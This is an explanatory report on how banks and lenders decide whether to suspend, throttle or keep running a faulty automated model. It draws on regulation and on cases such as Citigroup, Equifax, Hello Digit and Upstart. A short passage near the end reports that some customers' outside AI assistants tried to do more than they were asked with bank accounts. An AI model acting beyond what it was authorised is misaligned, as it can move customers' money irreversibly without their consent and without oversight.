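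The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance because they consider the technology new and fast-changing, and each bank has to choose suitable controls through its own risk management. The OCC said in April 2026 that the agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use such systems. For now, a bank whose AI agent misbehaves can apply the reasoning behind overlays and limits, but these supervisors haven't endorsed that use. The reasoning may also fit agents poorly, because an overlay corrects a number, while an agent takes actions. Meghji warns that an agent could follow one bad action with a thousand more in 20 seconds, before anyone notices.

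A firm would normally validate a replacement model before first using it, but the Federal Reserve recognises that an urgent business need may not leave time for this. In that case, sound practice includes telling the people affected about the model's limitations, as well as limiting its use or monitoring it more closely.

A hard stop often brings in an untested substitute. The bank may have a half-finished successor to its model, or a simplified version that it can assemble within hours. The team must then choose between a validated model that seems to be misbehaving and an unvalidated one that has not yet been used. The guidance lets the bank use the substitute, but with the same kinds of controls that supporters of continued use want to put on the original. If the bank must limit and monitor whichever model it runs, it gains less from stopping the original than it seems to.

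Fixed rules get even less scrutiny because SR 26-2 doesn't count them as models. If a bank replaced its model with a list of cut-offs written the same day, nothing in the guidance would prompt it to check them, even though a bad cut-off would harm customers just as much as a bad score.

### How long a service can be down

The rules that count most directly against an open-ended stop come from the UK, and they apply to services rather than models. Banks, building societies, payment institutions, electronic money firms and some other firms must identify their important business services. *Operational resilience* (2026), a review by the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat customers and markets, defines these as services whose disruption could cause clients intolerable harm or put the financial system at risk. For each one, the firm sets an impact tolerance, the maximum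 disruption it can tolerate before that harm or risk arises. Firms had until 31 March 2025 to finish the mapping and testing that would allow them to stay within their tolerances.

An impact tolerance always includes a length of time. The PRA, which has parallel rules for banks and insurers, gives 24 hours or the end of the day as examples. A firm can find its figure by imagining that the service is unavailable for a certain period, judging the damage, and lengthening the period until the damage becomes too serious. It can add a measure of volume, such as a limit on how long the service may run below a certain percentage of normal capacity.

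The PRA tells firms to ignore the cause and probability of a disruption when they set an impact tolerance, which makes the tolerance especially useful when nobody knows the cause of an incident. Suppose a bank decides that its customers can go without card payments for four hours at most. The harm to a customer who can't buy food is the same whether a supplier's data centre failed or the bank switched off its fraud model and held every payment. If the bank stops the model at 9:00 and payments stop with it, the bank has until 13:00 to get another arrangement working. A tolerance based on payment volume can also cover milder steps. If the bank has also said that it won't run below half of normal capacity for more than four hours, and it throttles payments to 30%, it has four hours to bring them back to at least half.

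The FCA rulebook chapter *SYSC 15A Operational resilience* requires a firm to be able to stay within its tolerance through a severe but plausible disruption. The FCA expects the firm to report any failure to do so. A team that plans to stop a model "until we understand this" should therefore know the tolerance of the service that depends on it and have a fallback that can start before the time runs out.

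The tolerance applies to the service, however, not the model, so a model can stay off for a year if something else does its job adequately. The rules are a reason against stopping the model only when the fallback is missing or too small, and they are a weaker reason where customers can go elsewhere. The FCA asks firms deciding which services are important to consider how urgently clients need them and whether other providers offer them. A new loan is usually less urgent than a card payment, and a borrower can apply to another lender, so a tolerance of days might be reasonable for loan applications.

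Both regulators also accept that a firm should not always keep a service going. The FCA advises that a firm should generally not stay within its tolerance if doing so would increase the risk of harm to clients. A firm may resume a degraded service, but usually only if the benefits of doing so outweigh the drawbacks of keeping the service closed until the repair is complete. The PRA says that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it, for example when a firm can't be sure of the integrity of its data.

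That example is almost exactly the case of the lender with missing debts. If staff review twenty approvals and find that the bureau's reports show debts the model never received, the British rules give the lender little reason to keep approving loans. The rules support keeping the model running only while the data seems sound or a limit makes the remaining risk small.

### Two Sigma's unrepaired models

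Two Sigma, an American investment manager, uses computer models to choose trades for its clients. In January 2025 two of its companies settled with the SEC over weaknesses in those models. They agreed to pay a combined penalty of $90 million without admitting or denying the findings, the trade publication Investment Executive reported. The SEC said the firm had known about the weaknesses and left them in place. Sanjay Wadhwa, then the acting head of enforcement, said that an adviser must address such vulnerabilities "promptly and fully" and that "doing nothing for years is not the answer".

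A second case illustrates what can happen in the meantime. In *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (September 2025), the SEC alleged that a former Two Sigma employee had secretly altered at least fourteen models between November 2021 and August 2023. He had presented the models as producing their own forecasts. According to the SEC, his changes made them effectively copy the forecasts of Two Sigma's other models, and he received millions of dollars in incentive pay as a result. Two Sigma traded securities in amounts and concentrations it hadn't intended. The SEC put the harm to certain clients at $165 million or more, which the firm repaid. Prosecutors brought criminal charges the same day the SEC published its allegations.

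Someone who favours stopping first could cite this as the natural result of "keep it running for now". The models kept trading for years, and nobody had a pressing reason to repair them. The failure was also hard to see. Knight's staff could watch unwanted positions pile up, but a model that copies another model's forecasts still produces plausible trades. Meghji considers this quiet kind of failure worse than a single catastrophic one. His example is a drifting model that makes thousands of slightly wrong decisions a day for months, unnoticed because nobody has set up monitoring.

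On the SEC's account, Two Sigma hadn't put reasonable controls in place, so the case doesn't show that keeping a model running under controls fails. If the allegations are right, one developer was able to change live models for 21 months without authorisation. Requiring a second person to approve any change to a live model would have dealt with that while trading carried on. A hard stop would have given the same protection, but the firm would have had to find another way to manage clients' money.

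The case also differs from an incident in which staff must choose under pressure whether to stop a misbehaving model. Two Sigma knew of a weakness, but there's no sign that it knew for most of that time that anyone was exploiting it. The case does show how easily a firm can drift from deciding to keep a model running to leaving it running by default. People have less pressure to fix a known weakness in a running model than to deal with a stopped one, which disrupts their work every day.

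### An expiry date and a named control

The sensible response to Two Sigma is to make continued use temporary and state exactly what makes it acceptable. The PRA already takes this approach with failing models. It treats the continued use of a model that persistently breaches its performance measures as an exception, which should be temporary, come with adjustments to the model's output, and have senior management's support. For each adjustment, the bank should record how it will decide when to reduce or remove it, and set triggers for prolonged use so that an adjustment that lasts too long leads to validation and repair.

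The PRA had ordinary model management in mind, where an exception might last months, but the same idea works over hours in an incident. At 9:20, the lender could decide to let the model keep approving loans of up to $2,000 until 13:00. Larger loans would wait for staff, and a named manager would check every half hour that none had gone out. If nobody renews the decision by 13:00, all contracts go into the queue.

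That last part matters most, because it ensures that the model stops if a busy team forgets about it. Anyone who wants to keep the model running has to come back and argue for it with whatever the morning's tests have found.

The control must be specific, because "enhanced monitoring" can mean that someone glances at a dashboard. A control that exists only on paper is no better, as Knight found with its $2 million limit. The lender's manager should therefore submit a test application for $3,000 as soon as the cap is in place and confirm that it reaches the queue.

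An expiry date offers no protection if people renew the exception without thinking. The PRA treats repeated adjustments for the same weakness as a possible sign that the model's design is flawed and that the bank should rebuild it. For the lender, a fair rule might be to require new evidence for a second renewal, such as a comparison showing that the morning's files match the bureau's reports. The lack of serious harm by 13:00 would be a weak argument for renewal, because the borrowers' first payments aren't due for weeks.

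## The case for reducing the model's role in agreed stages

A team that stops or caps its model during an incident has to choose the limit, the substitute and the time of the next review while the incident is under way. Supporters of staged containment want the firm to make those choices months earlier, by agreeing on a series of steps that each take more work away from the model and on a trigger for each step.

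Supporters of agreed stages think people disagree about stopping a model mostly because they argue about it during an incident. At 9:05 nobody at the lender can show whether the model is faulty or sound. On a quiet day beforehand, the same people can look up how often the approval rate has passed 50% in the last year, how many files staff can review in an hour and how many applicants give up after a two-hour wait. They may still disagree about the right thresholds, but they can settle on some. When the alert comes, the team only has to check whether an agreed condition has been met.

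In the best-known version of the sequence, Sultan Meghji's, the institution throttles the system, constrains it, puts a human in the loop, and then stops it fully. Meghji says most institutions that deploy AI have no tripwires defining abnormal behaviour, so nobody would use the off switch until the damage was done. He advises bank directors to ask what happens in the first hour after staff find a problem, and he considers "we'd turn it off" a poor answer.

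Meghji gives the order of the steps but not the conditions for taking them. Sumeet Chabria, a former Bank of America technology executive, told American Banker that a bank needs a rehearsed playbook that names the trigger, the fallback, the person with authority to act, and whoever will notify the regulator and the customer. Both men run consultancies, and neither offers figures comparing firms with and without such plans. The case for stages therefore rests mainly on reasoning, with some support from trading.

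### Four stages for the lender

The lender's plan might look like this. The pass rate is the share of applications whose scores meet the model's normal threshold, whether or not the lender then issues a loan.

| Stage | Trigger | What the model still decides | Substitute | Condition for relaxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle | Pass rate above 50% over 15 minutes | 600 applications an hour, picked at random | The rest wait in a queue | Pass rate below 45% for 30 minutes, then normal running |
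| Constrain | Pass rate still above 50% after 15 minutes of throttling | Loans of up to $2,000, within the same 600 | Staff decide larger loans; the rest wait | Staff explain the rise and find it harmless, then back to the throttle |
| Human review | At least 2 of 20 approved files contain wrong data, or nobody has explained the rise within an hour | Nothing alone; it proposes approvals | Staff confirm each one against the credit bureau's own report | 50 new files in a row contain no wrong data, then back to the $2,000 cap |
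| Full stop | A limit fails its test, refusals double for one customer group, or no other stage fits | Nothing | Staff hold every contract and tell applicants when to expect an answer | Staff have dealt with whatever set off the stop, then back to human review |

Suppose the jump to 55% begins at 9:00 and all the extra approvals are mistakes. By 9:15 the model has decided 300 applications and made 45 mistaken loans of $8,000 each, which puts $360,000 at risk. The throttle then starts, and over the next 15 minutes the model decides 150 applications and adds about $180,000 of mistaken loans.

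At 9:30 the pass rate is still 55%, so the cap takes effect. If a quarter of applicants want $2,000 or less, the model decides about 75 applications by 10:00 and mistakenly approves roughly 11 more small loans, worth at most $22,500. Meanwhile, staff have compared twenty approved files with the bureau's reports and found debts missing from six, which triggers human review.

By 10:00 the lender has put about $560,000 at risk. If the team had spent the hour arguing, the figure would be $1.44 million. The team didn't need to know the cause before 10:00 and only had to judge whether the debts in twenty files matched.

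Human review can't last long. If staff can confirm 60 approvals an hour while the model proposes 660, the backlog grows by 600 every hour. The plan also needs to limit the backlog, for example by closing the application page once 1,000 people are waiting.

### Designing a trigger

A usable trigger has a measure that staff can observe without knowing the cause, along with a threshold, a time period and the step that follows. "Escalate if approvals look unusual" has none of these except perhaps the measure. The threshold should depend partly on how disruptive the step is. If applicants are independent and the normal pass rate is steady, the lender's pass rate would exceed 50% by chance in some 15-minute period about once every two months. False alarms at that rate are tolerable for a throttle that delays a few hundred people, but the lender might want stronger evidence before it closes to everyone.

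The lender tightens the throttle when the rate reaches 50% but relaxes it only when the rate falls below 45%. If it used 50% for both, a rate hovering around that level would switch the throttle on and off repeatedly, and staff would soon ignore it.

A containment step can also lower the figure that triggered it without fixing the fault. If that figure were based on the loans the lender issued, the $2,000 cap would reduce it at once, and staff following the plan would then remove the cap. The lender should therefore keep scoring every application against the normal threshold, including those in the queue.

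An overall pass rate can hide serious harm to a small group. If a region supplies 5% of applications and the model starts refusing everyone there, the lender's overall pass rate falls only from 40% to 38%. The lender therefore needs separate triggers for each region or product, covering falls as well as rises. Knight's monitoring reports fell behind just when trading was heaviest, so the throttle should also start if the lender's monitor sends nothing for ten minutes.

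### Citigroup's mistaken basket

The best documented example of preset limits working without a diagnosis comes from Citigroup's London trading business. The FCA and the PRA described it in notices published in May 2024, when they fined the firm a combined £61.6 million.

On 2 May 2022 a trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value, creating a basket worth $444 billion. The cause was a human entry error, not a fault in an automated model.

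Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the basket, or about 57%, because parts of the order broke limits the firm had already set. The controls applied whether the trader had mistyped, misunderstood the screen or entered the order deliberately.

The other $189 billion, more than 3,000 times what the trader intended to sell, went to a trading algorithm. The firm had no hard block to reject the whole basket because of its total size. Its warnings appeared in a 711-line pop-up that showed only the first 18 lines without scrolling, and the trader could dismiss them all without reading the rest. The regulators also found that staff monitoring trades took too long to escalate the alerts they received.

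The algorithm was designed to sell the shares in portions over the rest of the day. By the time the trader cancelled the order, it had sold $1.4 billion, 24 times the intended sale but less than 1% of the order it had received. Its gradual pace happened to limit the sales and gave the trader time to cancel.

The block and the pop-up both detected that something was wrong. The block stopped its part of the order, but the pop-up left the decision to the person who had just made the mistake. The lender's triggers should therefore start the throttle automatically, and a person should have to act to lift it.

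A limit is easier to set for Citigroup than for the lender, because nobody at Citigroup would ever want to sell $444 billion of shares in one basket. A limit far below that would have blocked no genuine business. At the lender, a pass rate of 55% could be correct, and any limit tight enough to catch a fault will sometimes delay good customers.

### What regulators ask for in India, Singapore and the United States

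The Reserve Bank of India comes closest to describing the parts of such a plan. In paragraph 43 of its June 2026 draft, it says that continuity planning should cover "model unavailability, performance degradation, or failure" and include fallback mechanisms, such as "manual interventions, substitution, or back-up arrangements". Because the list includes degradation, a lender would need a fallback for a model that still runs but has become unreliable.

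Paragraph 43 applies to all models, while paragraph 60 applies only to AI models and calls for "override, suspension, or deactivation mechanisms, including kill-switch arrangements". Paragraph 14 lists milder responses. When a model's risk exceeds what the lender has decided to accept, the lender should take timely action, such as adding controls, restricting the model's use, repairing it or retiring it, and report to the board's risk committee.

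The draft doesn't put these responses in order or say what should trigger them. It uses "should" throughout, and the wording may change because the Reserve Bank issued it for consultation. Paragraph 25 could also count against milder stages, because it says a lender should not use "any model that harms consumer". Someone who favours stopping first could argue that a throttled model still harms the customers it decides about.

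The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued its final guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026. They cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Sections 3 and 4 take effect on 7 October 2027, and Sections 5 and 6 follow on 7 October 2028 (The Business Times, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*, 2026). According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the first phase covers oversight and risk management systems, and the second covers controls over the AI life cycle. Containment plans would probably fall in the second phase, so a Singapore bank may have two years to prepare them.

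MAS asks for something close to stages when firms use AI from outside suppliers. If a firm can't reduce the risk to a level it accepts, it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service, The Business Times reports. Firms should also assess contingency plans for unexpected behaviour before they choose a supplier's tool, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026). A lender that checks only after buying a model may find that the supplier offers an off switch but no way to cap loans at $2,000.

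For other AI, the clearest provisions are in the MAS draft of November 2025. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, a law firm's summary, says MAS proposed contingency plans for high-risk AI and clear controls for retiring AI that exceeds a financial firm's risk tolerance. The draft didn't count tools that only follow predefined rules as AI, so it wouldn't have covered a lender's fixed-rule fallback.

The US Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework is broader and less direct. The Treasury released it on 19 February 2026, and more than 100 financial institutions helped develop it, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Its 230 control objectives cover areas such as governance, validation, monitoring and outside suppliers.

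It sorts those objectives by a firm's stage of AI adoption, not by steps for containing a fault. Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions* explains that a questionnaire helps a firm determine its stage so that it can scale its controls to match. A small bank with one purchased model would start with fewer controls than a bank with hundreds.

The framework adapts a voluntary one that NIST published in 2023 for all industries. NIST's version includes mechanisms, with assigned responsibilities, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. A team could establish that a system meets this condition before finding the cause, because the condition concerns only what the system does.

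The US Treasury describes the framework as providing "practical tools and reference materials", so a bank without a staged plan doesn't break a rule by departing from the framework. It may still matter, because state regulators look to guidance like this for emerging best practice, according to Lowenstein Sandler.

Regulators in all three countries therefore support having a way to restrict or stop AI. None of the provisions described here sets a number at which a firm must act or requires Meghji's order.

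### Faults that no trigger describes

A firm writes triggers for failures it can imagine. Suppose a software error assigns each of the lender's applicants another applicant's debts. The debts across the whole group are unchanged, so the pass rate probably stays close to 40%. The model approves people who can't repay and refuses people who can, without setting off any of the triggers in the table.

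The usual reply is to stop the model by default if staff see something abnormal and can't match it to a stage within 30 minutes. This limits how long staff can argue about an unfamiliar fault and keeps the burden of proof on whoever wants the model to continue. But it also gives staff a reason to match an unfamiliar fault to a stage it doesn't fit, so the plan should let anyone who disagrees with the match call for the stop.

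A default stop only helps if someone notices the fault, so the lender needs a routine check that doesn't depend on the triggers. In paragraph 60, the Reserve Bank also asks for periodic human review of outputs and model-driven decisions to find anomalies. Staff who compared twenty random files a day with the bureau's reports would see the swapped debts on the first day. But if the error affected only one applicant in a hundred, they would have about an 18% chance of catching it each day, and it could easily last a week.

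Stopping by default is also unsafe for some models. When a fraud filter is faulty, the bank should by default switch to a substitute it has already tested, such as texting customers to confirm payments above a certain amount.

### A fault at half speed

Slowing down a faulty model does not fix it. At half speed, Knight's unwanted positions would still have grown by about $1.25 million a second, or more than $1.1 billion in 15 minutes. Meghji's misbehaving agent takes a thousand actions in 20 seconds, and would still take a hundred in the same time if its speed were cut by 90%.

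Supporters of stages reply that a firm doesn't have to start with the mildest one. For an order router, the agreed response to a breached limit can be an immediate full stop. The plan still helps because staff don't have to debate a limit the firm has already chosen.

Judging by its figures, the lender should probably start with a stop too. Compared with holding every contract from 9:15, the throttle and the cap put about $200,000 more at risk by 10:00, but they gave 225 of the 900 people who applied in those 45 minutes an immediate answer. If the rise really is a fault, that is about $900 in mistaken lending for each immediate answer, which is too much when most loan applicants can wait an hour.

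This lender would do better to hold all contracts at the first trigger while staff run the replay and compare some files. It could then return to normal running in stages, through human review, the cap and the throttle. Meghji's warning about pulling a model offline mentions payments, fraud screening and collections, but not new loans. His order of steps suits services that people need immediately, and a lender has less reason to follow it.

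### A switch nobody has tried

More stages mean more mechanisms that can fail. The throttle might slow applications from the website but not those from brokers, or the queue might delete anything older than a day. In Chabria's words, "a kill switch you haven't tested in production isn't a control", and the same is true of a cap.

A firm that relies on a supplier for its model has less control over the model's role. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, told American Banker that banks need to press suppliers to provide kill switches and report failures, and that some contracts need rewriting. The firm should find out whether it can operate the switch itself or has to call the supplier, and whether it can reach the supplier at night.

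The remedy is to run regular drills, as Mace recommends, but extend them to every stage and to the return to normal. Staff can feed made-up figures into the monitor to check that a 55% pass rate starts the throttle. A ten-minute test with real applicants makes about 100 people wait. Staff should repeat the drill after any large software change, because a new release can disconnect a working switch.

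A live test costs more when the model protects people continuously. If the bank turned off its fraud filter for ten minutes, it would let through about 13 thefts the filter would have caught, worth about $6,700 in total. Turning the filter off for only 1% of payments for the same ten minutes would cost about $67. This smaller test would show that the switch works, but not that the fallback can handle 100,000 payments an hour.

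## How fast the harm grows and whether it can be undone

People who disagree about stopping a model often have different models in mind. Someone may be thinking of Knight Capital, which lost millions of dollars a minute, while a lender is thinking of loans that take months to go bad. Both may be right about their own case, so a team has to estimate how much harm a delay would do with its own model.

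The basic estimate is a multiplication:

Cost of delay = harm per decision × decisions per hour × hours to containment

The team then adds the cost of reversing the wrong decisions, plus any harm it can't reverse. Harm per decision is an average over all the model's decisions, including the correct ones.

Suppose the lender's fault instead lowers approvals from 40% to 25%, so the model refuses 180 sound applicants an hour. If each loses $20 worth of time looking for another loan, the harm is $3,600 an hour, or $3 for each of the 1,200 decisions. A two-hour delay therefore costs $7,200. Staff then contact the 360 applicants and process their applications again, which adds $5,400 at $15 each. By that time a third of the applicants have borrowed elsewhere and will each pay $400 more in interest, which adds $48,000.

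The total is $60,600, and nearly 80% of it comes from the more expensive loans. If staff contact everyone the same afternoon, when only a tenth have borrowed elsewhere, the total falls to $27,000. That saves slightly more than stopping the model an hour earlier would.

The estimate applies only if the model is faulty. It also assumes that harm per decision stays the same, which may be wrong. Thieves who discover that a fraud filter has stopped working will probably try larger payments.

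### Six uses compared

| Use | How fast the harm grows | Who bears it | Whether the firm can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | Within seconds | The firm, and others who trade at distorted prices | Rarely; it can trade out of a position, but only at the market's price |
| Instant payments (thefts let through) | Within seconds for each payment | The customer or the bank, depending on the law and who authorised the payment | Only if the receiving bank still holds the money |
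| Loan approvals | Over minutes and hours, though losses appear months later | The lender, and borrowers who can't repay | Usually, until the money goes out |
| Loan refusals | Over hours and days | The applicant | Mostly, if the lender makes contact before the applicant borrows elsewhere or loses a purchase |
| Account freezes | More for each customer the longer the freeze lasts | The account holder | It can lift the freeze and refund fees, but not undo a missed rent payment |
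| Collections | Within minutes for messages, over weeks for referrals and lawsuits | People already behind on their debts | It can withdraw a referral, but not a threatening message |

How easily a mistaken loan approval can be undone depends largely on when the lender sends the money. If it does so at 5 p.m., staff have all day to find the mistaken approvals, and they can cancel one by phoning the applicant, who will be disappointed. Once the money has gone, each mistaken approval costs the lender $2,400 on average if 30% of these borrowers default on $8,000 and the lender recovers nothing.

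Some lenders have nearly eliminated that interval. Upstart is a US company whose models assess borrowers for more than 100 banks and credit unions. In the *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), its chief technology officer, Paul Gu, said most borrowers who qualify for instant funding on its small loans receive the money about 90 seconds after approval. Fast payment helps honest borrowers but leaves a response team almost no time to catch a mistake before the money goes out.

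Stopping a model that wrongly freezes accounts doesn't release the accounts it has already frozen. If it freezes ten accounts an hour for a day, customers have lost a combined 2,880 hours of access by the time the bank stops it. If staff then take five days to release all 240 accounts at a steady pace, customers lose another 14,400 hours. For people who can't reach their money, as happened at Bank of America and Wells Fargo, finding and releasing their accounts is even more important than stopping the model.

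Banks often use outside agencies to collect debts, so they may be late to learn that an AI-generated message is faulty. In American Banker, Elaine Duffus of Wolters Kluwer questioned whether an agency would have to tell the bank about complaints or a change to such a message. The bank can't respond to a bad message until it hears about it, which could be weeks later. Duffus also said that borrowers in collections have fewer protections than people applying for credit and are already in distress.

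### Three weeks of wrong credit scores at Equifax

Equifax, a credit bureau, keeps records of people's borrowing and sells reports and scores to lenders. On 17 March 2022 it changed the code on a server that calculated scores. CFPB (2025), an order by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, found that Equifax had put "test code" into the live system. Some scoring models depended on the current date, but the server supplied a fixed date.

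This could lower a score if, for example, a model counts late payments from the past 24 months but measures from a fixed date that is six months old. If a woman missed a payment 27 months ago, the model should ignore it, but it calculates the payment's age as 21 months and counts it against her.

Equifax found in its own analysis that more than 600,000 people had scores that were too low by at least 10 points, 139,000 of them by at least 25. The CFPB said thousands of people may have received worse credit terms. It found that the error lasted until 8 April, whereas Equifax (2022) said it fixed the fault on 6 April. Equifax also said that fewer than 300,000 people had a shift of 25 points or more, which is consistent with the 139,000 figure if the other large shifts were upwards. Equifax pointed out that a changed score doesn't necessarily change a lender's decision.

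Based on the CFPB's dates, Equifax's server gave about 27,000 people a day, or about 1,100 an hour, a score at least 10 points too low. If Equifax had investigated for two hours before containing the fault, about 2,300 people would have been affected in that time. That harm would have been real but tolerable if the check prevented a mistaken shutdown of a service many lenders relied on. The fault lasted three weeks, which was far too long. The CFPB's findings don't give a date for the first warning, so outsiders can't tell how much of that time Equifax spent unaware of the fault and how much it spent responding.

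Lenders would have struggled to notice the fault. Equifax told Freddie Mac, a government-backed company that buys mortgages, that about 12% of the scores released in the period may have been wrong, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Equifax issued wrong credit scores for millions of consumers*. Most of those errors were probably small. A lender's approval rate might have fallen by about one percentage point, too little to set off a sensible trigger, and its own model would have passed every test that reran last month's applications.

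The harm took longer to correct than the code. Equifax gave lenders updated scores, according to its consumer page *Credit Scores*. But a group of lawmakers complained that it had waited more than three weeks to alert lenders and hadn't alerted consumers at all (Office of Senator Warren, 2022). By the time a lender received a corrected score, an applicant might already have lost a house or accepted a more expensive loan.

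The same delay is clearer in a second Equifax error, from March 2022, which duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 people's files, so that one debt in collection could appear as two. The CFPB found that Equifax fixed the code on 12 April but didn't finish removing the duplicates until at least November. While cleaning up, Equifax discovered 10,000 more duplicates that its systems had created since January 2020.

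The order required Equifax to comply with the law and pay a $15 million penalty, which also covered failures in its handling of disputes, according to CFPB's *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*. That summary contains no mention of payment to the people with wrong scores. Equifax's chief executive had told investors in June 2022 that the impact would be "quite small", and Equifax later explained that he meant the effect on its own finances. He may well have been right about that, but a team that judged the harm from delay by the firm's losses would have had little reason to hurry.

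### Hello Digit and the daily complaints

Hello Digit charged $5 a month for a savings app. Its algorithm used data from a user's checking account to calculate how much the user could spare, then moved that amount into savings. Sometimes it moved too much, and the user's bank charged an overdraft fee. The company had promised that the tool "never transfers more than you can afford" and said it would reimburse any overdraft fees.

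When the CFPB took action in August 2022, Hello Digit had received nearly 70,000 reimbursement requests since 2017, or about 35 a day. It received complaints about overdrafts every day. Vixio's *Hello Digit, Goodbye Savings*, which drew on the consent order, reports that the company knew the algorithm didn't work as intended and estimated that it caused around 1–2% of users to overdraw. Until at least mid-2020, the company refused to reimburse anyone for more than two overdrafts.

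An overdraft fee is one of the easiest financial harms to reverse. If Hello Digit had refunded every fee promptly, it could fairly have argued for running the algorithm while engineers improved it, because most users were saving without trouble. The refunds were a compensating control, which the company weakened by capping them. It could also have restricted the algorithm without knowing why it misjudged people's balances, for example by blocking any transfer that would leave less than $300 in the account.

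A trigger based on a sudden jump in complaints would not have helped, because complaints came in every day. As at Two Sigma, a known weakness stayed in a running system for years. For this kind of fault, a firm needs to set a fixed limit, such as one overdraft per thousand users a month, before staff get used to the complaints.

According to the CFPB's *Hello Digit, LLC*, the company had to pay a $2.7 million penalty and at least $68,145 to users whose reimbursement requests it had denied. If each overdraft fee was $35, the $68,145 would cover roughly 1,900 overdrafts. It wouldn't necessarily cover later harm, such as a bill that went unpaid because the account was empty.

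### Refusals that look safe

A lender can easily mistake wrong refusals for caution, because refused applicants cannot default and the loss figures may even improve. The lender also never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Defaults will eventually expose a faulty model that approves too many people, but one that refuses too many may go unnoticed unless someone watches the approval rate or refused applicants complain.

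Upstart gave an unusually open account of a model that became too cautious. In the third quarter of 2025 its conversion rate, the share of genuine rate inquiries that end in a loan, fell from 23.9% to 20.6%. The company said its models had responded to economic signals by approving fewer people and raising interest rates. Dave Girouard, the chief executive, told investors that the model was "maybe overreacting". Gu said that in hindsight you could call it "a bit of a false negative", and that part of the reaction came from sampling and measurement error. Upstart said it had since changed its methods and expected to halve the unwanted monthly swings.

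Upstart (2025), the company's official results, gives a less frank account, describing the platform as "performing exactly as designed". Both accounts can be true, since a system can work as its builders intended and still respond too strongly. The results report 428,056 loans for the quarter, which implies about 2.08 million inquiries. If the conversion rate had stayed at 23.9%, about 69,000 more people would have taken out a loan. This is only a rough measure of the overreaction, because some of the caution may have been sensible and the mix of applicants also changed.

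Girouard argued that a model that overreacts is better than one that underreacts, because Upstart's model had corrected itself after overreacting. He has a point for whoever funds the loans. The model was too cautious for a few months in 2025, but the results of earlier lending were still disappointing after more than two years. According to Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), most of its personal loans from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2024 belonged to quarterly groups that it still expected, in June 2026, to miss their target returns.

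Girouard said the model still approved the strongest borrowers, at somewhat higher interest rates, and mostly refused weaker applicants. Those applicants probably had the fewest alternatives. Approval in November doesn't help a woman who needed $3,000 in August to repair the car she drives to work, although she could have tried another lender.

The caution also cost Upstart money. It made about $2.9 billion of loans, while analysts had expected $3.3 billion, and its shares fell 14.8%, according to American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025). An analyst at Jefferies found the company's explanation confusing and at odds with the wider market. Bloomberg Government's *Lending Platform Upstart Sued Again Over AI Performance on Risks* (2026) reported that an investor sued in April 2026, alleging that Upstart had calibrated the model too conservatively.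 No court has upheld the claim.

Upstart let the model's decisions stand throughout. "We don't overrule the model," Girouard said. The policy protects against executives loosening lending standards to meet a sales target. But during an incident it would rule out most of the responses a team might need, and it leaves applicants depending on the model to correct itself.

### Why agents leave less time

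A firm using a scoring model can intervene after the score and before the action, as the lender does when it holds contracts in a queue. But an AI agent could change a customer's address, raise a transfer limit and send the money before anyone has looked at the first step.

Harm can also grow much faster. If someone needs one minute to notice Meghji's misbehaving agent and another to press the switch, the agent will have taken 6,000 actions. At only $5 of harm per action, the total is $30,000. The clean-up may cost more than that, because staff have to work out what each action did before they can reverse it. A lender can correct 180 mistaken approvals with one procedure, but an agent might have made payments, sent messages and closed accounts, which need different procedures.

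In October 2026 several US banks acted against AI agents before they fully understood them. Some customers had given their banking passwords to outside AI assistants, and some of the assistants reportedly tried to do more than the customers had asked. Morgan Stanley started blocking third-party agents from its platforms, and JPMorgan Chase also restricted them, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*, which relayed reports by Reuters and Axios. Neither report confirmed that any customer had lost money.

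The banks couldn't easily tell whether an agent was following instructions or exceeding them. A banking source told Reuters that nobody could simply call the activity unauthorised when customers had shared their passwords. Blocking was still reasonable because customers could log in and make the payment themselves. Some banks separated reversible uses from irreversible ones. Citi lets customers share limited information through approved providers but doesn't let outside agents make transactions, and Charles Schwab is developing controlled connections that restrict transfers.

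*Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Black Enterprise, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase, Citi and Ally Bank have warned customers that they could bear the losses from such agents. Chase added that it might not be able to reverse authorised transactions. These warnings don't automatically override federal law, which may protect customers against some unauthorised electronic transfers. Still, a bank that doesn't expect to pay for an agent's mistakes has less reason to act quickly, so it should include the harm to customers in its estimate, whoever is liable.

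### Public cases from 2026

There appears to be no well-documented case from 2026, up to December, of a named financial firm suspending its own automated decision model during an incident or knowingly leaving a faulty one running. The best supported case of containment is the blocking of agents belonging to other companies.

*69% of financial institutions have pulled the plug on an AI chatbot* (KESQ, 2026) reports a survey of more than 500 financial services leaders by Sinch, a communications company. Of the organisations that had deployed AI in customer communications, 69% had pulled it back at least once. The article names no firms and concerns messages to customers, not decisions on loans or payments. The rate was higher among firms with the most governance, perhaps because they are better at noticing faults, so a firm that has never withdrawn an AI system may not be watching it closely.

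Two other prominent incidents fall outside the subject because neither involved a faulty model making decisions about customers' money. JPMorgan Chase had trouble processing transactions on 16 November 2026, which it blamed on a software bug in its hardware systems (The Business Times, *JPMorgan Chase bank reports 'software bug' is disrupting transactions*). The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts in 2025 after a customer service bot failed to reduce calls as expected (ITPro, *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*).

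The lack of cases from 2026 is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. The CFPB published its findings on Equifax almost three years after the error, and Hello Digit's overdrafts went on for about five years before the bureau acted. If similar incidents happened in lending or collections in 2026, the details may not appear until 2028 or later.

### When to stop at once and when to check first

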